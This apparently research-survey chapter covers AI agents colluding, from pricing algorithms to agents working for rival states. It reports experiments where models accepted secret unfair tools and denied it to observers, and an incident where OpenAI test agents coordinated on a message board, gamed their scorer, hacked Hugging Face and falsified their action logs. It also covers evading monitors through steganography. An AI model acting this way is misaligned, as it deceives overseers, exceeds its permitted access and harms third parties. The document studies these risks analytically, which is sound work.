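The algorithms also stopped cooperating when cooperation was not worthwhile. Given this market's profits, the repeated-game condition requires a δ of at least about 0.4. At a δ of 0.35, the index fell to 16%, and the coarse list of available prices could account for most of that 16%. Algorithms without memory, which cannot punish a price cut, also earned little more than competitive profits.

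### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, partly because firms rarely disclose how their software sets prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations and inferred which had adopted pricing software from abrupt changes in their pricing. In local markets with only two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had, according to Lee's summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026).

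If the software had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, a station should have gained by adopting it alone. The pattern therefore points to weaker competition between the programs. It does not show how competition weakened, because the researchers could not force a station to cut its price and watch how its neighbour's software responded.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can skip the long training because they have already learned from a great deal of text about markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same kind of simulated market. In each round, an agent received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Its prompt, or plain-language instructions, was to maximise long-run profit, and did not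 mention cooperation, retaliation or that the competitor was also a machine.

The researchers tested two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. In one, they told the agent not to take actions that would undermine profitability. In the other, they noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Prices were substantially higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to a monopolist's. The average price with the second version was 1.69. GPT-4 had already answered correctly when the researchers asked whether lower prices sell more, so the extra sentence changed the agent's emphasis without adding information.

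The effects of wording were also hard to predict. The researchers added a statement to the second version saying that profit received sooner is always preferable. In theory this should weaken cooperation, but the average price hardly changed, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

The agents' written plans may help explain why prices stayed high. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the main experiment mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A further test showed that the plans influenced prices modestly. The researchers rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Inserting a sentence about undercutting lowered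 the price by about the same amount.

The agents' actual retaliation was mild. Under the first prompt, when one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was about 1 cent lower in the next round. Under the second prompt, it was only about a fifth of a cent lower. This is consistent with punishment, as Fish and colleagues argue, but it is much weaker evidence than a forced price cut followed by a price war.

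In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first prompt's test with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, though today's strongest models are newer still. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit of 27.2 gives an index of about 43%. The newer model still kept prices high but did not come as close to a monopoly as GPT-4 had.

### When both sellers use one model

Rival sellers might also get their prices from the same model. Cao and Hu (2026) analyse this case mathematically in *LLM Collusion*. They give the model a propensity (how strongly it leans towards recommending high prices) and an output fidelity (how closely its recommendations follow that leaning). Retraining changes the propensity over time.

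If fidelity is below a critical level, prices always become competitive in the long run. Above that level, competitive prices and high prices are both stable, and the model's initial propensity determines which the market reaches. With perfect fidelity, the market ends in full collusion unless the propensity starts at an extreme. The critical level comes from the equations, and no one could look up its value for a commercial product.

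Users raise fidelity when they configure a model to give consistent, reproducible answers, which is usually sensible. Infrequent retraining also helps high prices last, because each retraining uses a larger batch of data and a run of unusual results is less likely to return the market to competition. The range of starting points from which the outcome is uncertain shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch roughly halves the range.

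Armed forces also want consistent systems. But Cao and Hu's mechanism depends on retraining one model that both sides use, and rival militaries would be very unlikely to get their model from a shared supplier. If each ran its own copy of the same open-weight model, the copies would start with the same tendencies, but each military would retrain its copy separately.

### Is it really collusion?

Critics have long objected that these algorithms train slowly. At a mid-range setting, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its price once a day, or about ten days for software that changes it every second. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue, although their algorithms began to raise prices much earlier. Language models largely remove this objection, since most of the markets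 that settled in Lee's experiment did so within 30 rounds.

A more serious objection is that high prices can result from poor learning. An algorithm that explores too little may never discover that a lower price would earn more, and two such algorithms can look like a cartel. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) that demonstrates this. In an older study by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), Q-learning algorithms restricted output, which raised prices, but they restricted it even more when they had no memory and so could not have punished a rival.

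The algorithm's design matters too. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices could end up competitive if an algorithm also learned from the profits it would have made at other prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the two groups' algorithms explore differently, and that those that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

Calvano and colleagues have the stronger argument about their own algorithms. The forced price cut led to a punishment, and cooperation nearly disappeared when the algorithms were short-sighted or had no memory. In about half of the main runs, neither algorithm could have earned more by changing its strategy while the other kept to its own. Across all the runs, the average loss from not playing the best response was only 0.2%, smaller than it would have been if the algorithms had simply failed to learn.

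The evidence for cooperation is weaker for language models. Lee had four sellers compete for 200 rounds, using cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Gemini and Claude kept prices high, but after the first 30 rounds they mostly stopped reacting to each other. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. Since undercutting usually drew no such response, the high prices seem to have lasted more through inertia than through the threat of punishment.

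Some of the high prices were plainly mistakes. In four of the 20 markets where every seller used Gemini, prices stayed at 3.00, where Gemini always opened. This was so far above the monopoly price that each firm earned less than half what it would have made under competition. Yet in their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A government that read similar notes from a cyber agent might conclude that it had uncovered a truce when the agent was just stuck.

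Part of the dispute is over what counts as collusion. Calvano and colleagues require a scheme of reward and punishment before they call high prices collusion. Fish and colleagues apply the term to any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. The broader definition makes sense for a regulator, because customers pay the higher price whatever caused it. The narrower one is more useful when the agents work for rival governments, because it distinguishes a truce from inactivity.

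Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), is already screening markets for algorithmic collusion. Its *AI and collusion* (2026) nonetheless describes a young field with "no overall consensus" and lists only a few studies of real markets.

### When the algorithms differ

Most of these experiments paired an algorithm with a copy of itself, but rival states would be unlikely to use identical systems. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced one difference at a time between two agents, mostly using an open-source DeepSeek model. Two matching agents that valued future profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when one agent valued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one agent instead could not see the other's past prices.

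When a language model was paired with a Q-learning algorithm, their prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds. The language model kept its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning algorithm kept changing its own price and did not respond. Pairing language models of different sizes had a much smaller effect. A large model and one less than half its size still reached prices 21% above the competitive level, although they took more than twice as long as two large models. The smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

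Lee's experiment comes closest to pairing American and Chinese systems. The table gives the profit index for markets with one model, markets split evenly between two, and a market with one seller for each model. Lee ran each market 20 times and counted a run as settled if prices had almost stopped changing by the end.

| Models in the market | Profit index (Δ) | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
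| Claude only | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini only | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 14 |
| GPT only | −15% | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 16 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 5 |

A negative index means firms earned less than they would have under competition. In the GPT-only markets, this was mostly because prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

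DeepSeek, the Chinese model, cooperated with the American model Gemini about as profitably as Gemini did with itself, but hardly at all with GPT, another American model. Gemini's prices started and settled high, which pulled DeepSeek's prices up. DeepSeek then charged about six cents less than Gemini and took the larger share of the profit. GPT never stopped adjusting its price, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling, whatever the other model was.

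These differences are suggestive at best. In Lee's main test, no mixed market differed significantly from the average of its single-model counterparts after a correction for the number of comparisons. Lee also used each company's cheapest model with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

Another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, paired small models from OpenAI, xAI and Google in a market where firms chose quantities. According to Lee, pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Rival governments therefore could not assume that their agents would fail to cooperate just because different companies had built them. Differences in the agents' information and goals seem more likely to hinder cooperation.

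### From rival sellers to rival states

Cyber agents could easily interact as often as pricing algorithms do, but their rounds might not repeat as theirs do. A firm survives a price war and can raise its price again the next day. An agent that deletes its rival's only foothold on a network may never meet that rival again, so it would face little risk of retaliation. Systems that advise leaders in a crisis would have only a handful of rounds, far too few to learn by trial and error. They might still predict retaliation from the first round, much as GPT-4's output expressed concern about price wars that nobody had mentioned.

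Prices are also unusually easy to see. Sellers on Amazon can look up a competitor's current and past prices with a simple query, whereas cyber agents try to hide their actions. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, hiding one side's past prices from the other removed about two thirds of the price increase. A cyber agent could also mistake a rival's restraint for incompetence. Patrol drones would be closer to the pricing experiments, since each side can watch how near the other's aircraft come.

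American and Chinese agents would differ in their instructions as well as their models, and a government might hope to prevent a truce through instructions alone. Pricing experiments give mixed evidence on whether this would work. An order to consider only immediate profit weakened cooperation in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, but a milder preference for early profit had no effect on Fish and colleagues' agents. Keppo and colleagues' agents also responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

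The analogy is weakest on who benefits. A firm tells its algorithm to maximise profit, and high prices increase it, so the algorithm is doing what the firm asked even though customers lose. No agent in the pricing experiments described here gave up its own firm's profit to help a competitor.

Whether a cyber agent would have any reason to cooperate therefore depends on how its government scores it. Suppose each agent at the port gets 1 point for every day it removes the other side's software, and both sides reinstall overnight whatever they lost. An agent then earns 1 point a day for striking and 0 for holding back, whatever the other agent does, so neither agent would gain from a truce.

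Now suppose that each agent also gets 3 points for every day on which its own software survives. Both then get 3 points a day in a truce and 1 in a fight, while an agent that strikes when the other holds back gets 4. The agents are now in a prisoner's dilemma, and by the same condition as before, a truce can last if tomorrow's points count at least a third as much as today's.

In this example, the governments created the incentive by rewarding their agents for keeping access as well as for removing the enemy's software. If the scores reflect what both governments want, the truce is restraint that both accept. If Washington mainly wanted the Chinese software gone and chose its scoring carelessly, the same truce works against US interests, even though the US agent is pursuing exactly the score it was given. Pricing algorithms make this failure plausible because they reliably find cooperation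 that their objective rewards, whether or not anyone intended it.

The pricing experiments provide no evidence that agents would hide their cooperation. A firm can see its own prices and profits, and some of the agents wrote openly about colluding. In Lee's experiment, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek used a word such as "collude" or "collusion" in their notes between 21% and 34% of the time. Nothing in these experiments rewarded an algorithm for misleading its firm, whereas the truce at the port depends on false reports.

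## Do AI agents collude without being told to?

AI agents have colluded without being told to, both in experiments and in a serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026. In the cases below, agents accepted tools described to them as unfair, broke rules they had correctly stated in their own reasoning, and sometimes denied what they had done. The agents in the pricing experiments, by contrast, were doing what their firms had asked and had nothing to hide. None of the agents in the cases below worked for rival governments, and those in the OpenAI incident all belonged to one company.

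### An offer of a secret alliance

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether language models would join a secret alliance when they were free to refuse. Four agents played a game against each other, and the researchers offered one of them a tool that it could share with a partner of its choice. The tool worked only if both agents accepted, and neither was penalized for refusing.

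The researchers used two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, make claims about them and risk elimination if they lose a challenge. In Cleanup, players collect apples but must also keep a shared river clean, or the apples stop growing. The researchers offered two tools: a private channel for messages between partners, and a private hint about how to play, such as never challenging the partner's bluffs. The standard wording of the offer openly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players.

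Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. When the researchers described the same tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, Qwen took the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90%, while Claude took the channel every time and the hint 49%. Under the same neutral wording, both models accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time, so they were not just agreeing to everything.

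The prompts also told the agents to maximise their survival and points. Removing that instruction made no difference to the eight open-weight models. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel. Raising ethical concerns in the offer had a stronger effect, cutting acceptance to 16% or less among the larger models, though three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time.

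The offer of a channel normally came from the game's designer, so a model might have assumed the channel was part of the game. Leaving the designer out changed little for most models, but GPT-4.1 then accepted the channel only 52% of the time, and a small Qwen model stopped accepting it altogether.

Willing agents often failed to form an alliance because they approached a partner that refused. When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the hint, they chose Claude at least 95% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance. An AI system that tried to collude with a rival government's system could also choose one that refuses.

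The alliances that did form worked well. Zeng and Rudzicz had four small open-weight models play full games. In Liar's Bar, agents with the private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. About 80% of their private messages revealed the sender's cards, and 74% included a promise not to challenge the partner.

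These agents cheated the other players, but not the researchers, who had told them to win. Using the tools helped them follow that instruction. An agent at the port could keep a truce only by failing at its assigned task, which is a much bigger step. The experiment is better evidence that agents will accept a secret partner than that they will betray a principal.

### Denying it afterwards

Zeng and Rudzicz also tested four newer models in Liar's Bar, though stronger ones have come out since. The table shows how often each model accepted the tools. The last column shows how often it later denied having accepted the neutrally described channel when the observer could see only the model's own report.

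| Model | "Unfair" channel | Neutral channel | "Unfair" hint | Neutral hint | Denied taking the neutral channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The newer models refused "unfair" offers more often than most of the older ones, but every newer model accepted the channel every time when the wording was neutral. Some also behaved differently when the prompt mentioned observation. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted "unfair" offers 68% of the time, but only 36% of the time when the prompt added that an outside evaluator could inspect its decision. Claude Sonnet 5 refused every tool whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one who could not see what it chose. A model that is more careful when it expects an evaluator may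 look safer in a test than it is in use.

The denials are the part of this experiment most like the false reports from the port. The agents nearly always admitted accepting a tool when the observer could check the record, but three of the four models sometimes denied it when the observer could not. The researchers counted 72 denials in 456 reports about the secret tools, and in 65 of those cases the agent also chose to keep the tool. Threatening to deduct points for accepting a tool did not consistently make denials more common.

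The two OpenAI models denied accepting secret tools but never denied accepting fair ones. Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting both kinds, so it may not have been trying to hide collusion in particular. The setting is also a weakness, because Liar's Bar is a game about bluffing and the models could have seen a false statement to an observer as another move in the game. Each figure in the last column comes from only 15 trials.

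### A message board at OpenAI

Unlike Zeng and Rudzicz's agents, which were given a secret channel, agents at OpenAI made their own in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company and describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

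OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated from the others. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

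Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers had not intended this, Wijk and colleagues explain, but it is sometimes hard to tell whether anyone could exploit a flaw. The developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks have this problem. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

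Agents given impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to pass. Several noticed traces of other agents on an internal service they all used. On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join when they could reason for longer.

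Within hours, the group could produce the correct flag for any task, and an agent could have submitted it for full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by the wrong method. OpenAI had set up no such check. Over the next four days, hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool the check they expected, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

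GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models on the message board. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, it nearly always refused a private channel that was labeled unfair in the offer. The message board had no such label, and the agents that found it often expressed delight. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts.

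### Who did what

About ten hours after the board began, its founder met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which let it run much longer. The founder sent over its notes, and the newcomer became the group's main coordinator. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it reasoned. It sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and many recipients passed on parts of their work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the newcomer.

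The agents also developed rules under which one agent would "own" a job and others could call for a hold or veto a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate.

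Other attempts went worse. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and set off an action nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures, which let a reader verify who wrote a message, but one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

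### Agents that risked their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents that had nearly used up their budgets. One volunteer had permission to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent announced a test that might crash its system and then sent no more messages. The others warned everyone not to repeat the test.

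A third agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it to honour its commitment because the result would save "hundreds" of others. In its reasoning, the agent expressed reluctance to throw away its remaining budget but also cited fairness and the benefit to the group. It apparently went through with the test.

Many of these agents had little to lose by making these sacrifices. An agent that had already seen its flag believed that the scorer would fail it whatever it did, and recruiters used this belief to persuade it. One agent that still had a large budget worried about giving up its chance, then decided that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". An agent that still expected to pass was more careful. It had invented one of the group's experiments and was about to run an ambitious version, but it estimated the risk to its own task at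 over 10% and cancelled the test minutes before submitting.

Even so, the cooperation was more generous than the repeated game predicts, since players in that game have no reason to cooperate in the last round. At OpenAI, some agents set up experiments whose results would reach the board only after their own runs had ended. One called this "altruistic" in its reasoning and noted that it would never see the result. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents shared discoveries freely and did not seem to free-ride on others' work. A habit of helping other agents, learned in training, explains this behaviour better than fear of retaliation does.

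### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents looked there for private data that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials that somebody had left exposed online and shared them on the board. The next morning, it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work and joined in.

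Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined the attack, and about 700 took part in total. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running simultaneously, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

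Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping their peers or strengthening the group. Another agent had assigned 25 of the 100 to the work. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

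The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines.

The group could also restrain its members. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had found the way into Hugging Face's servers vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed.

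None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered it. One reasoned that reporting was not its task, others saw no way to reach anyone, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. This weakens the hope that a large conspiracy will fail because one of its members reveals it. Copies of one model do not decide independently, so if one copy would keep quiet, the others probably would too. If each of 1,200 agents instead had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be less than one in 100,000.

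Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 records, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small tests. The agents wrote about fooling the automated scorer but rarely about deceiving people, and the evidence that they tried to deceive people is weak. But the investigators were reading the same records that the agents had learned to alter, so they could not rule out falsification that was harder to spot.

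### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them for a long time, and messages from other agents drew the models away from their goal. The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents.

Nobody told the agents to collude in July, but their training had encouraged something very similar. In training, models could use an official tool to work together. OpenAI later found that in rare cases they had also learned to leave notes for each other when that tool was off, and that training had rewarded them for it. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

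The word "rare" seems doubtful because the agents quickly began communicating again when the conditions for it returned, though that combination of conditions may be unusual. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it, and others began discovering such notes the next day. Agents were using a message board again in late June. OpenAI replaced the system they were using on 6 July, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. Agents were communicating again by the following afternoon.

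OpenAI has a better argument about its commercial products, which run with safeguards and instructions that the test agents lacked. In a preliminary experiment after the incident, adding OpenAI's standard product set-up made models over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. That is reassuring for ordinary customers, but an army would want a cyber agent to break into systems, so it would probably remove some of the same safeguards.

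OpenAI and the outside investigators also disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to steal, while Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the scorer was usually the stronger reason, although the two were hard to separate. A way to fool the scorer would help the whole group, unlike a stolen solution, which would help only agents with that task. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the attack was more of a collective project than OpenAI's account suggests.

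### The wiki

Other OpenAI agents had already built a message board on the public internet. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents using 3,700 different names posted 18,000 messages over six weeks. The agents chose their own names, so the number of agents may have been different from the number of names. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* puts about 17,000 of the posts on DSEwiki, a German programming site. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

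These agents had timed tasks that involved finding information online. OpenAI had intended to let them read websites but not write to them. The agents exchanged answers and discussed ways around their restrictions. The software developer Simon Willison suggests that the time limits gave them a reason to share. When a moderator started deleting their pages in June, the agents began making backup copies. Their activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut them down, but resumed briefly at the start of July.

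Fortune (2026) reports a smaller case on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, where agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July, leaving links to help each other with tasks. The wiki cases make it less likely that the Hugging Face incident was a product of ExploitGym alone, because agents with a quite different kind of task also found each other and cooperated.

The public learned about DSEwiki from outside researchers in September, more than two months after most of the activity had ended. OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement reported by CTech, the company said the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment found during training, testing or use. Thousands of posts on a public website went unreported for that long, so the lack of any known case on a military network is weak evidence that none has happened.

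### Would agents on opposite sides do the same?

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of OpenAI's research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Similar agents may understand and trust each other more easily. American and Chinese systems would have less in common, so they might take longer to form a group than these agents did.

The OpenAI agents' goals were also compatible. One agent could pass its test without making another fail, and a method for fooling the scorer would help them all. They colluded against their own developer and Hugging Face without ever having to help an opponent. At the port, each agent has orders to remove the other's software, so if one succeeds, the other's government loses something it wanted to keep.

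The agents may have been helpful because training gave them a habit of helping any AI agent they meet, or only those that seem to be on their own team. The first habit might extend to a rival government's agent, but the second would not. We can't tell from the incident which explanation is right, because everyone on the board was on the same side. Researchers could find out with a fairly simple experiment that gives agents directly opposed tasks and access to a shared message board, without suggesting that they use it.

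The agents were also trying to pass a test, not to gain power for its own sake. They took control of other companies' systems mostly because they thought it would help with scoring. This makes the incident weak evidence for joint action against both governments, which would require systems with lasting goals of their own. It is better evidence that a badly designed task can give many agents the same reason to break the rules, and that they may then organise themselves to do it.

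### How serious was it?

The investigators estimate that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, but they could read very little of this material themselves. Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied on other AI agents to search and summarise them, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

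The investigators' understanding changed a great deal as they got more data. Records from their first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and they learned about the main coordinator and the falsified records only on their third visit. They could not run the research model themselves. They had also agreed with OpenAI to limit the investigation to seven questions, which did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

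OpenAI could also redact private information from the published report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what they noted. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. Wijk and colleagues say their worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgment calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators emphasise different dangers. Greenblatt, who did most of the analysis of the records, is mainly concerned that nobody has a good way to understand what large groups of agents are doing. He thinks this problem is growing faster than AI tools are helping to solve it. It helped that the agents in this case wrote their reasoning in ordinary language and were not generally much more capable than people, but he expects future cases to lack those advantages.

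Cotra's assessment is more dramatic. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. At the end of August, she expected that agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden foothold inside an AI company within six months. She based her estimate partly on how quickly agents had gone from cheating alone to cheating in groups of hundreds. But no agreed scale exists for measuring how close an incident is to a takeover, and these agents made little effort to hide from people, as they presumably would have to in a takeover.

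Outside observers also disagree. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries most about the agents' ability to create their own ways of communicating, which he thinks could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considers the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem and objects to describing the agents as if they were people. He has a point about the systems, since better isolation would have kept these agents from finding each other. A company can isolate agents it tests on its own machines, but two governments cannot do the same when their agents meet on a network in a third country.

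## Could systems built by rivals find each other and exchange hidden messages?

Two rival agents that met on a foreign network would each have to find out whether the other would cooperate. The agents at OpenAI hardly faced this problem, because they could recognise each other as copies doing similar work. At the port, the American agent can tell that it has found hostile software, and perhaps that an AI system controls it, but not whether that system would accept a truce or report the offer.

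### The risk of going first

If the American agent proposes a truce and the Chinese agent is loyal to its government, Beijing will learn of the offer and can expose it or quietly exploit it. American operators may also see the message. The agent that receives an offer has reason to distrust it, since either government could send a false one to test its own agent or trap the other's. Each agent therefore does better to let the other go first, so two agents willing to cooperate might never find out about each other.

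Let p be the chance that the other agent is willing, G what an agent would gain from cooperating, and L what it would lose by revealing itself to a loyal counterpart. Making an offer is worthwhile only if the expected gain, pG, is larger than the expected loss, (1 − p)L. Rearranging gives:

p > L/(G + L)

If the harm from exposure would be three times the benefit of cooperation, an agent has to be more than 75% sure that its counterpart is willing to cooperate before it makes an offer.

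Small steps make mistakes less harmful. Soldiers on the Western Front could stop shooting at supper time without proposing a truce, and start again if they had misjudged the enemy. Similarly, an agent could leave the other agent's software alone for a day. But a day of inaction has many innocent explanations, so the other agent can learn very little from it.

*Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad et al., 2026) found that when models had no guidance on how to identify willing partners, one of the three tested still did so more often than chance, and monitors missed most of these successes. But in each trial, all the agents ran on the same model, and the researchers had told the willing ones that others might share their role. Agents working for rival governments would have neither advantage.

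### What "undetectable" means

Steganography means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text or behaviour. It differs from encryption, which makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists. An operator who found encrypted messages passing between the port agents would know that something was wrong, even if they couldn't read them.

In the strict sense, a hidden message is undetectable if a monitor cannot distinguish the distribution of texts that contain hidden messages from the distribution of texts that don't. A distribution is all the texts an agent might write and how often it would write each one.

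For example, imagine that a routine report comes in two versions. An honest agent sends version A 50% of the time, and an agent that is hiding messages sends it 60% of the time. A monitor that flags every version A will catch 60% of the reports with messages, but its false-positive rate, the share of innocent reports it wrongly flags, will be 50%. The gap is 10 percentage points, and no monitor that judges one report at a time can do better. In general, the largest possible gap is:

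½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the probability of a text x when there is a hidden message, Q(x) is its probability when there is none, and the sum covers every possible text. If the two distributions are identical, the gap is zero, and a monitor that flags 5% of texts without hidden messages will also flag only 5% of texts with them, no matter how many it reads. With the 10-point gap, a monitor could identify the dishonest agent fairly reliably after several hundred reports.

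Cryptographers have designed schemes that meet the strict standard, but these usually depend on keys that the sender and receiver set up in advance.

Monitors also rarely have a baseline of innocent text to compare messages with. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that building one for a model's written reasoning is circular, because a researcher collecting innocent examples would already have to know which ones hide something. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models, and odd wording may only be a side effect of training, so they propose judging a text by how it changes its readers' decisions. A government that intercepted messages from a rival's system would have even less to compare them with, since it would probably have seen little of that system's ordinary writing.

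### How well models can hide a message

In *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this ability. They divided it into separate skills and tested six models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. GPT-4 encoded and decoded text accurately 92% of the time with one common method and 54% with another. Without discussing it, GPT-4 and a copy of itself settled on the same simple encoding scheme about 56% of the time and on the same complex one about 16%. When copies had to coordinate without being noticed by an overseer, which was also GPT-4, they succeeded about 26% of the time.

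Motwani and colleagues concluded that models of that time could not manage advanced steganography, but that GPT-4 was a marked improvement on its predecessors. *Steganography in Large Language Models* demonstrates that hidden messaging can also arise without instructions, as an indirect result of training pressures.

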